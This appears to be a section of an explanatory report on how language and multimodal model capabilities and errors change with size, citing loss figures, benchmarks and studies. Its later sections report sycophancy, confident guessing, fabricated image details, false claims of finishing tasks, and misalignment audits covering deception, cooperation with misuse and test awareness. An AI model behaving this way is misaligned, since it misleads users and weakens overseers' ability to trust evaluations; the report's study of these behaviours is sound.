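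Specialisation trades breadth for performance on a single task. *LoRA Land* (Zhao et al., 2024) reports that base models of up to 8 billion parameters, adapted separately to each of 31 tasks, beat GPT-4 by 10 points on average. Predibase, the company behind the experiment, sells this kind of adaptation, and GPT-4 received no comparable training on the tasks. Still, a business with one well-defined task and enough examples often has to choose between an adapted small model and an unadapted large one. If it chooses small models, it has to maintain a separate adaptation for each task, and any of them may do badly on requests that don't resemble its training examples.

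### Different capability at the same loss

In late 2026, the two leading American developers published figures showing how far capability can rise with little change in pretraining loss. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which proposes pacing development by loss (covered in "Is size a sound basis for regulation?"). As part of the proposal, it gives the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of the company's own code. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which gives the losses of Anthropic's models.

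Kaplan compared the losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, computes the public index by combining results from many benchmarks and giving more weight to success on harder ones. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the fullest account of Kaplan's figures:

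| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so 0.279 doesn't mean that Claude predicts text three times better than GPT-4o. Comparisons within a company are more informative. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 on Epoch's scale is slightly larger than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and pretraining loss accounts for almost none of it. Nearly all of the gap comes from reinforcement learning and the longer reasoning it teaches, but these figures don't show how much each contributes. They also don't show that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are the same size, since models with different parameter counts can have the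 same loss.

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss tends to put a lower bound on its capability but not an upper one. A single capability score can also mislead. GPT-4.5 scores 12 points below o3 on AECI, but it correctly answered 62.5% of the questions in SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of obscure facts, while o3 got 49% right. Better pretraining seems to have given GPT-4.5 more knowledge, but most of the benchmarks in an index like AECI reward reasoning.

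Pretraining has become a larger source of progress again. As the newsletter thezvi points out, OpenAI's loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although a change of tokenizer before GPT-4o may distort that comparison. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, seven times faster than before. At Anthropic, loss fell from 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, its best released model, to 0.225 for an internal model of November 2026, while AECI rose from 179.4 to 186.3. Not all of this progress comes from bigger training runs. IT之家 reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Better pretraining methods can improve small models too, so this progress doesn't necessarily favour large ones.

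### How long do open and consumer-hardware models take to catch up?

Capabilities that first appear in closed models reach open ones within months. Epoch AI found that, since January 2026, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. Its previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months and about 7 points.

Open models aren't necessarily small. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that people pay to use closed models for. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so few of its users could run it on hardware they own.

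Epoch estimated in August 2025 that a single consumer graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. That card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, has 32 GB of memory, enough for a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, so the estimate mostly concerns mid-sized models. Phones can hold only much smaller models, which are presumably further behind. Epoch also warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, which would make the lag in everyday use longer than measured.

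The length of the lag depends on how researchers measure it. One method compares the dates on which the first closed model and the first open model reached a given score. *How far behind are open models?* reports that, by this method, DeepSeek's R1 took 4.3 months to match the score that OpenAI's o1-preview reached in September 2024. The same analysis describes a bias that makes the gap look longer. The first model to pass a given score has often had some luck on the test, and closed models get more chances to be lucky because testers usually run more of them.

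The comparison is also biased in the other direction, because it covers only released models. Anthropic's internal model of November 2026 was 6.9 AECI points ahead of the company's best released model, nearly as large as the gap Epoch measured between open and closed models. The lag behind developers' in-house models is therefore longer than four months.

### What small models still lack

Small models have the most trouble matching large ones on rare facts. OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper relative of o1-preview, scored 70.0% on the AIME mathematics competition, compared with 44.6% for o1-preview. But on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall, o1-mini scored 8.1% and o1-preview scored 42.7%. GPT-4o mini, which doesn't reason at length, scored 8.6%, so reasoning training had not improved o1-mini's recall. Size and obscure knowledge are linked closely enough that some researchers estimate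 the parameter counts of closed models by asking them about niche facts. A search tool can fill many of these gaps if the fact is written somewhere the tool can find it and the model searches when it needs to.

Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and one that gets 99.9% right has the same chance of completing 693. The difference would barely show on a short test. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues gave models the knowledge and plan they needed and asked them only to keep a running total over many turns. Larger models stayed accurate for far more turns, even compared with small ones that were almost perfect on a single turn. Models also made more errors once their own earlier mistakes were in the text. Greater size did not fix this, but reasoning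 before each answer did, so a small model can regain some of its reliability on long tasks by doing more computation.

A small model may match a large one on a task partly because the testers have already done some of the work. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026), the security company AISLE tested eight models on a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had said Claude Mythos Preview found. All eight spotted it, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has 21 billion parameters and uses 3.6 billion for each token. But AISLE had isolated the relevant code first, whereas Mythos Preview had to find the flaw in a much larger body of code. Suppose a codebase contains 10,000 functions, one of them faulty, and a small model wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It would raise about 500 false alarms for one real find, and someone would have to check them all. A small model could still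 be useful inside a system that narrows the search and tests each suspected flaw, but any match with the large model would then be partly due to the rest of the system.

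## What changes when a model also takes images, audio or video?

Adding image, audio or video input to a language model brings new kinds of error and gives attackers another kind of input to exploit (covered in "Does safety training hold equally well at every size and for every kind of input?"). It also makes the model's size harder to state.

### How an image becomes input

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images. Suppose someone gives one a photograph and asks how many chairs are in it. The software resizes the image, for example to 224 × 224 pixels, and cuts it into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 patches. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a patch starts out as 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers.

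A vision encoder then processes all the patches together. This separate neural network, usually trained to match images with captions, often has a few hundred million parameters. For each patch, it produces a list of numbers describing what the patch shows in the context of the whole picture. The language model can't use these lists directly because it represents words in a different numerical format. A small network called a connector converts the lists into image tokens, which join the question's tokens in a single sequence. The language model then processes this sequence as it would text and writes its answer one token at a time.

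Researchers call this design late fusion because the model combines the image and the text only after the encoder has processed the image. In an early-fusion model, a single layer converts the 588 numbers of each patch directly into an image token, without an encoder, and one network learns to process both images and text.

### Scaling laws for images and text

Most developers add an encoder to a finished language model. The alternative is a native multimodal model, trained on several kinds of input from the start. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models, most with 0.3 to 4 billion active parameters, on captioned images, documents that mix pictures with text, and plain text. The models' losses fitted Chinchilla's equation, with image tokens counted in D, the number of training tokens. For early fusion, the exponents were 0.301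 for parameters and 0.335 for training tokens, close to the values for text alone. Ten times as much training compute, C, lowered the loss by about 13% on image captions and 9% on plain text. The best number of parameters grew as C^0.526 and the best number of tokens as C^0.473, so a developer with a larger budget should increase both at nearly the same rate.

The fitted equation predicted the losses of models with 8 billion parameters with an average error of about 0.6%. These models were only twice the size of the largest ones used for the fit, and Shukor and colleagues leave open whether the equation holds at much larger sizes.

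Early and late fusion reached almost the same loss for the same compute, with early fusion slightly ahead in small models. Early fusion also needed fewer parameters and less memory. However, these comparisons used models trained from scratch, and a developer who already has a good language model starts with an advantage. A native model needed fewer than 100 billion tokens to catch up on captions with a 1-billion-parameter model already trained on 2 trillion tokens of text, but perhaps a trillion to catch up on mixed documents and text.

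### What "size" means for these models

A late-fusion model can grow in three ways: a larger encoder, a larger language model, or more tokens per image. Its training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6(N_v × D_v + N × D)

where N_v is the number of parameters in the encoder, D_v is the number of image tokens it processes, and N and D describe the language model as before. An encoder with 400 million parameters adds 5% to a language model with 8 billion parameters, but 67% to one with 0.6 billion.

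A model's parameter count doesn't show how many tokens it uses for an image. Doubling the height and width of the resized image raises the number of patches from 256 to 1,024, and the language model then needs about four times as much computation to process it. The extra detail can determine whether the model can read small print, since a larger language model can't recover what resizing has blurred. Many developers merge neighbouring patches to save computation, which may lose some of that detail. Two models sold as "8B" can therefore differ greatly in how much of a picture reaches the language model.

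### Seeing and reasoning in small models

A multimodal model can get worse at visual perception when its language model is smaller, even if the image encoder stays the same. In *Downscaling Intelligence*, Endo and Yeung-Levy (2025) connected one type of encoder to Qwen3 language models with 8, 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters and trained each combination on the same data. From the largest model to the smallest, scores fell only modestly on science questions and general questions about images, but fell by 48% on locating a described object and by 38% on judging which images look alike. Scores generally fell more on tasks that depended more on the image, as measured by how much the 8-billion-parameter model's score dropped without the image.

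These tasks still mix perception with reasoning, so a further experiment used a separate model for each. The first model described the details in the image that were relevant to the question. The second answered the question from that description, without access to the image. Shrinking only the first model's language component from 8 to 0.6 billion parameters cut accuracy by 15 percentage points on familiar kinds of task and by 7 points on MMStar, a benchmark outside the training data. Shrinking only the second model cut accuracy by about as much. Even on questions meant to test logic, weaker perception reduced accuracy at least as much as weaker reasoning.

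Perception in this experiment includes choosing the relevant details and putting them into words, so a small model may have lost information that its encoder captured. Endo and Yeung-Levy suspect that ordinary training requires small models to learn too many different ways of using an image. Their remedy, Extract+Think, trains one model specifically to describe the details needed to answer each question and has a second model reason step by step.

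| System | Language model parameters | Familiar tasks | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.6 billion | 65.9% | 37.2% |
| Single model | 1.7 billion | 76.8% | 40.9% |
| Extract+Think | 0.6 + 1.7 billion | 80.3% | 46.6% |
| Extract+Think | 1.7 + 4 billion | 85.3% | 52.6% |

The smaller pair is best compared with the single 1.7-billion-parameter model, which it beats by 3.5 points on familiar tasks and 5.7 on MMStar. Part of that gain comes from distillation, because an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model wrote the descriptions used in training. The pair also trained on 2.4 million visual examples rather than 1 million, although a version trained on only 0.4 million still scored 78.0% on familiar tasks and 42.6% on MMStar. InternVL2.5, a conventional model with a 0.5-billion-parameter language component, scored higher than the smaller pair, at 83.2% and 48.2%, after training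 on 64 million examples. Weak perception in small models therefore comes partly from training, and developers can reduce it without adding parameters.

### Do larger models still make the typical mistakes?

Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench*, tested several open model families at more than one size. They edited real photographs to remove an expected object, such as the wheels of a skateboard, or to give something an unlikely attribute, such as a squirrel with spiky quills. Other questions asked models to count many similar objects or to find the difference between two pictures. The table gives accuracy when the models answered without reasoning step by step:

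| Model | Removed objects | Unlikely attributes | Counting | Finding differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 47.0% | 49.2% | 58.6% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 55.6% | 53.4% | 63.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 50.1% | 53.5% | 66.7% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 64.5% | 55.4% | 66.9% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 43.2% | 48.7% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 48.0% | 56.3% | 69.3% | 79.9% |

The larger model does better in every pair, but the benefit ranges from 0.2 to 15.5 points.

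**Hallucinated objects.** A model hallucinates when it reports something that isn't in the image. *NoLan* (2026) examined cases in which LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, wrongly reported an object, and found that the encoder's output alone was usually enough to determine whether the object was present. In those cases, the language model seems to have introduced the error by filling in what such scenes normally contain.

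POPE, an older hallucination test, tests whether a model can tell if a given object is in a picture. A 1-billion-parameter model already scored 89.9 on it, according to *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024), so the test leaves little room to show a benefit from size. On the harder HallusionBench, *InternVL3* (2025) reports a rise from 41.4 at 1 billion parameters to 59.1 at 78 billion. Large models still hallucinate often. Qwen2.5-VL 72B got 44% of the questions about removed objects wrong, and when it reasoned step by step it did slightly worse than the 7-billion version. Newer training doesn't reliably help, since *InternVL3.5* (2025) reports small declines from the previous generation at some sizes, including 241 billion parameters.

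**Miscounting.** Models count less accurately as the number of objects grows. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) found that most models' estimates were off by less than 10% for fewer than ten objects, but that errors grew quickly beyond 30. Qwen2.5 did better with 32 billion parameters than with 7 billion, yet Kimi-VL, which has only 3 billion active parameters, was about as accurate as the larger Qwen. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) found that models make more mistakes when a picture mixes several types of object. In *GroundCount* (2026), models counted correctly between 64.0% and 74.7% of the time, and parameter count alone didn't explain the failures.

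One explanation for counting errors, given in *CountVideoBench* (2026), is that encoders learn from captions, which seldom include the number of objects shown. But *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting* (Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues, 2025) reports that retraining only the layer that turns the model's final internal state into words improved accuracy by up to 21%. This would have been impossible if the encoder had already lost the number, so at least some errors arise after the encoder.

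Multimodal models have poor spatial judgement, and size improves it less than it improves answers to academic questions. In the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), scores on MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions with images, rise from 36.5% to 55.9% between the 2- and 8-billion-parameter models. Scores on VSI-Bench, a spatial test, rise only from 53.9% to 59.4%, and the 4-billion-parameter model already has almost all of that gain. *SpatialBench* (2025) ranks some small models with specialised spatial training among the best open models.

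Part of models' difficulty with spatial questions is unrelated to vision. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026) posed spatial questions in text alone. Qwen2.5 scored 34.8% with 3 billion parameters and 42.6% with 72 billion, compared with 74.4% for people. *More Than Seeing* (2026) compares models trained on images and text with matched models that received blank padding in place of the images. On written spatial problems, increasing active parameters from 71 million to 3 billion raised scores from 15.4% to 44.3% for the models trained with images, and from 15.1% to 39.9% for those trained with padding. Most of the improvement therefore occurred even without images in training.

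The strongest models still score well below people on spatial tests. GPT-5.2 solved 50.0% of the problems in *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026), while people solve about 79%. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models questions that people answer at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. On the physical and spatial questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% and people 94.9%. Across the whole test, Astra also scored 53.6%, OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6 Luna 21.0%, and Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, 25.5%. The researchers attributed 53% of all failures to perception and only 5% to faulty logic, although they had excluded questions that tested eyesight alone.

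A model may recognise a familiar subject and answer from memory instead of from the picture. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models on altered pictures of familiar subjects, such as five-legged dogs and Adidas logos with four stripes. The models answered every question about the original subjects correctly but averaged 17% on the altered ones, where about 76% of their answers matched the usual version. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, which suggests that the familiar setting had prompted many of the wrong answers.

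Frontier models of 2026 can also answer from a scene they recognise instead of from what the image shows. *Mandela-Bench* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the faces of public figures in famous photographs and asked 36 models who was in the picture. Kimi K3 named the missing person in 62.1% of its responses. Even where it could tell that the new face, shown alone, belonged to someone else, it judged the full photograph authentic 63.6% of the time. In a related test, all 21 models explained what was wrong with an edited photograph better when they saw only the altered part, with a caption naming the event, than when they saw the whole famous scene. They had the knowledge and could see the edit, but recognising the scene made them worse at explaining it.

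A model's size doesn't reliably predict this failure. When told to check people, objects and dates against what they knew, Qwen3.5 with 122 billion parameters correctly identified 31.5% of the alterations, and the older Qwen3-VL with 235 billion identified 26.9%. Having more knowledge therefore doesn't ensure that a model uses it to check a picture. The results don't show that larger models do worse, though this might be expected because they remember more, and they did do worse when asked to give a well-known saying a new ending.

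### Why a high score may not mean good eyesight

A model can often answer a question about an image without the image. The wording may reveal the answer, the wrong options may be implausible, or the question may have been in the model's training data. A blind baseline measures this by running the same test with the images removed. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) uses four conditions: image and question, image only, question only, and neither. All four include the answer options.

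*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) found that many benchmark questions needed no image and that some had leaked into training data. It introduced MMStar, a benchmark whose questions people had checked one by one, and the best of 16 models scored below 60%. *MMMU-Pro* (2024), a revision of the MMMU benchmark, filtered out questions that text-only models could solve.

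The filter was less effective against newer models. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 the 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions without their images. It answered 829 (48%) correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing among four options and 76% when it had the images. Across six benchmarks, four frontier models kept an average of 70 to 80% of their normal scores without the images. On a separate set of visual questions with no images attached, the models tested described details of the missing picture more than 60% of the time on average, without expressing doubt.

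A small model can also exploit these clues. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark. Without access to the X-rays, it beat every frontier model they compared it with on held-out questions and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

A larger language model can therefore score higher without being any better at using images. Suppose a small model scores 30% without images and 50% with them, while a large one scores 50% without and 65% with. The large model leads by 15 points when both have images, but the images add 20 points to the small model's score and only 15 to the large one's. Comparing those gains directly is slightly unfair to the large model, which had fewer questions left to gain. As a share of the questions each model missed without images, the gains are 29% for the small model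 and 30% for the large one, so by that measure they use the images about equally well.

GPT-5.1 did worse on most categories of question when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when the image was left out without warning. A blind baseline may therefore underestimate how much a model can do without seeing the image if testers tell the model that the image is missing.

Removing every question that a model answers correctly without images can also remove good questions. When Asadi and colleagues removed all the questions that any of three models had answered correctly this way, 428 of the 1,730 in MMMU-Pro remained. But if three models guess independently among four options, at least one will be right 58% of the time, so luck alone could remove more than half of a sound test. The remaining questions are also the ones on which the models' habits lead to wrong answers.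 On a microscopy benchmark with five options per question, GPT-5.1's score dropped from 61.5% to 15.4% after the removal, below the 20% expected by chance. The method can help to compare the models involved, as its developers say, but the new scores don't measure how well each one interprets images.

Better test design can avoid much of this. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* asks for free-form answers instead of multiple choice. Without the images and videos, GPT-6 Astra's score on it fell from 53.6% to 6.6%. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark, includes runs that leave out either the image or the question.

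### Video and audio

Most models treat a video as a series of still images, so the number of tokens grows with its length. At 256 tokens per frame, 50 frames take 12,800 tokens and 500 frames take 128,000, before any merging of patches. Sampling fewer frames saves computation but can miss brief events, since 50 frames spread over a ten-minute video are 12 seconds apart. The encoders' weaknesses, such as poor counting, also carry over to video, and the model must track objects as the camera moves.

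Guo and colleagues found that 23 of their 25 models scored lower on videos than on images. The average drop across all 25 was 7.3 points, compared with 2.2 for people. The gap varies widely among strong models, at 4.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 14.8 for Claude Opus 5.5. Video benchmarks also need blind baselines, in which models answer without seeing the video. Frontier models kept most of their scores without visual input on six benchmarks, two of which were video tests.

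Audio can enter a model in much the same way. An encoder processes short slices of sound, and a connector turns the results into tokens. A system can also transcribe speech and pass on only the text, but this discards tone of voice and background noise. The controlled comparisons of model size described here all concern images or text, so they are weak evidence about whether a smaller language model also processes audio less well.

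## Which errors and misbehaviours shrink, persist or grow with size?

Errors in text, like errors in images, change unevenly with model size. Larger models are better at recovering from a wrong step in a calculation. In some model families, but not others, they also cope better when someone changes the numbers in a familiar problem. Large models still give confident wrong answers and flatter users, and in some families both problems have grown with size. The effect of size is hardest to determine for misaligned conduct, such as deceiving a user or cheating on a task, because such conduct depends heavily on training and models may recognise the tests.

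### Corrupted reasoning

Language models often continue work that another model or a person began, which may contain mistakes. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the first few steps of worked solutions to school mathematics problems and asked them to finish the solutions. The researchers damaged the steps in five ways. For each kind of damage, every model completed 100 problems twice, once from the correct steps and once from the damaged ones.

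Small models lost 50 to 60% of their accuracy when a worked solution contained an arithmetic error, but robustness improved steeply with size, by 0.194 (about 19 points on a scale of 100) for each tenfold increase in parameters. In one problem, a woman joins 9 groups that each contain four other players. The correct solution begins with 9 × 4 = 36, and the altered one with 9 × 4 = 15. A model that doesn't check the multiplication carries the 15 through to its final answer.

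Redundant steps, such as remarks about birth years in a problem about two people's ages, lowered accuracy by no more than 6%, even in the smallest models. The slope with size was only 0.006 because there was little error to remove. Errors from changes of unit were more persistent. Mid-sized models lost more than 5% of their accuracy when a solution switched units, for example from minutes to seconds in a problem that asked for hours, even though the arithmetic was still correct. Missing steps lowered small models' accuracy by about 10%, and larger models did slightly better.

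With 100 problems, a score of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so the smaller differences may be noise. The models also came from seven developers, and the sizes of the closed models are guesses. The slopes therefore combine the effects of size, training and age. These limitations probably don't account for the steep slope for arithmetic errors, but the shallow slopes are hard to tell apart.

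### Familiar problems with new numbers

A model that knows how to solve a problem should also be able to solve it with different numbers. In *MGSM-Pro*, Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026) tested this with 248 school mathematics problems in nine languages, including English and Twi, a language of Ghana. They changed the names or numbers, or added an irrelevant sentence, and averaged the results over five versions of each problem.

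When test questions were altered, Google's Gemma 3 models lost a larger share of their accuracy as they grew from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models lost less at 120 billion than at 20 billion. On questions with new numbers and an added irrelevant sentence, accuracy fell from 71.6% to 54.7% for the largest Gemma and from 79.1% to 71.4% for the larger gpt-oss.

Memorisation may explain part of Gemma's result. Changing only the numbers cut the largest model's English score from 95.6% to 81.6%, while changing the names and adding an irrelevant sentence cut it only to 93.3%. The original problems had been public for years, and a larger model can remember more of their answers. This would raise its score on the originals but not on the new versions. The new numbers may also have made some sums harder.

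Reasoning may also explain the difference between the families. Xu and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could, but the gpt-oss models don't allow this, so those models ran at their lowest reasoning setting. GPT-4.1, a closed model without a reasoning mode, scored almost the same as the larger gpt-oss on the original problems (79.5%) but dropped to 63.5% on the modified ones. Models with similar scores on one test can therefore differ greatly in robustness.

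### Confident wrong answers

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues argued in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024) that larger models are more likely to guess when they don't know an answer, instead of saying so. They tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reformatting information, and classified each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant.

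In one study, larger models with more post-training gave more correct answers but avoided fewer questions. As a result, wrong answers made up a growing share of the responses that weren't correct, exceeding 60% for several models with post-training. The study counted text that wandered away from the question as avoidance, and models without post-training often produce such text, so avoidance wasn't always an admission of ignorance. The most recent models also differed from the early ones in size and post-training, so the results don't show that size caused the whole change.

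SimpleQA, the test of obscure facts, separates the two effects better because it records right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. This table combines results from *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) with two later results from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). The last column gives wrong answers as a share of questions the model didn't get right.

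| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong when not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 36.9% | 39.6% | 48% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 98% |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 63.4% | 28.5% | 69% |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 84% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |

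A larger model makes fewer false statements than a smaller one only if its extra knowledge outweighs any extra guessing. The larger Claude gave more right answers than the smaller one, but also nearly twice as many wrong ones. GPT-4o made fewer errors than GPT-4o mini because it could answer more questions correctly; when they couldn't, both models almost always guessed instead of declining to answer. The larger o1-preview made fewer errors in total than o1-mini, even though it was more likely to guess.

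OpenAI's two later small models show how much training matters. They know about the same amount, but GPT-5-thinking-mini gives about a third as many wrong answers as o4-mini because it declines to answer about half the questions. A smaller model can also be less likely than a larger one to give a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave wrong answers to 26% of the questions it did not answer correctly, compared with 48% for the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5.

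*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind OpenAI's article, blames the way most tests score answers. If a wrong answer and an abstention both earn zero points, a guess can never lower the score, so developers who optimise for the test train their models to guess. The proposed remedy is to set a confidence threshold t, award one point for a right answer and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one. A model with probability p of being right then expects

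p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points, and a model that is 60% sure expects to lose 0.6 points by answering.

To benefit from such a rule, a model must be able to estimate its chances of being right reasonably well. Large models can often do this before post-training. OpenAI's GPT-4 report found that, on a set of multiple-choice questions, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.007 after pretraining to 0.074 after post-training. The task is easier for a small model that knows nothing about a subject, because it can decline every question, while a model with partial knowledge has to judge each one.

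Extra reasoning doesn't always help a model decide when to abstain. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of that model's system card (the developer's report on its testing), thezvi notes that a higher effort setting often turned "I don't know" into a wrong answer. Later training can improve related forms of honesty. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, one of its largest models, was less likely than previous models to hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task.

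### Agreeing with the user

A model is sycophantic when it tells users what they seem to want to hear. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues put a short biography of the user before each question and checked whether the model's answer matched the views such a person might hold. Larger models gave matching answers more often. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, agreed with the user on more than 90% of the questions about philosophy and language-processing research.

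Google researchers found the same trend in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023). Agreement with the user's opinion rose by 19.8% when PaLM grew from 8 to 62 billion parameters, and by another 10% from 62 to 540 billion. Larger models are better at inferring a user's opinions from a few clues, which may explain part of the increase. Most of the questions had no right answer, so the results didn't show whether a larger model would also abandon a fact it knew.

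A test of sycophancy has to count good and bad changes of answer separately, much as SimpleQA separates errors from abstentions, because a model that never changed its answer would avoid flattery but also ignore valid corrections. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues challenged three leading models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. The models changed their answers in 58% of cases, going from wrong to right in about 44% of all cases and from right to wrong in only 15%. The researchers counted both as sycophancy, so the 58% figure is a poor measure of how often flattery made an answer worse.

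More recent evidence suggests that larger models can resist pressure better. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn, Free-form Conversations*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) had users push 17 models to change position over several turns and recorded when each model gave in and how often it switched sides. Larger models and reasoning models resisted better, while post-training for helpfulness made models more sycophantic. This doesn't directly reverse the earlier results, because matching a stated opinion once is different from yielding under repeated pressure.

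One test in *Fragile Thoughts* had a similar result. Aravindan and Kejriwal left a correct equation in the solution but added that the problem's author believed a false one, such as 3/4 × 4,000 = −8,528. Small models lost about 10% of their accuracy, and larger models lost slightly less. However, the test covers only a narrow form of sycophancy, deference to a third party's absurd equation, and wouldn't detect excessive praise or agreement with a user's bad plan.

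Training can make a model more or less sycophantic without changing its size. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that the model flattered them. The company said that new training rewards, including one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the effect of the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. People often rate agreeable answers highly, so training on their ratings can make a model of any size more sycophantic.

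Training can also reduce misbehaviour, and a remedy developed on one model may work on a larger one. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 to search for training methods that would correct ten failures, including sycophancy and deception. The agents tested each idea by training the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, though the difference in size between a phone model and the largest systems is much greater.

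### Misaligned conduct

Anthropic measures misaligned behaviour with an automated audit in which one model investigates another. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of the method, describes 2,300 sessions for each model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. The investigator model writes the tested model's instructions, plays the user, simulates tool results and can rewind the conversation to try something else. A separate judge model scores the behaviour on about 30 dimensions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* includes both deception by the model and cooperation with a user's attempts at misuse under misaligned behaviour.

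Kaplan used scores from recent system cards in his reply to OpenAI's proposal on pretraining loss. IT之家 gives them in what he presents as rising order of model size:

| Model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

These are average ratings, so Haiku's 3.19 doesn't mean it misbehaved 3.19% of the time. In Petri, the auditing tool Anthropic released in 2025, the judge rates each behaviour from 1 to 10, and a higher number means more of it. If these ratings use the same scale, the gap between Haiku and Fable is about 6% of the range. Many minor lapses can also produce the same average as a few serious ones.

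Release date doesn't explain the whole pattern. Haiku 5.5 has the worst score, although it was the last of the three 5.5 models to be released (The Indian Express, *Anthropic unveils Haiku 5.5, its third AI model in a month*). Fable 5.2 came out after Opus 5.5, so its small advantage could reflect newer training. Kaplan cautions that models' growing awareness of being tested complicates the trend (see "Why might a test result from one size not hold at another?").

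System cards for earlier models show a less regular pattern. Anthropic's audit found Claude Opus 5 better aligned than both Sonnet 5 and the larger Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 was better aligned than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 but slightly worse than Opus 5. It was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse and to accept users' unproven claims of authority.

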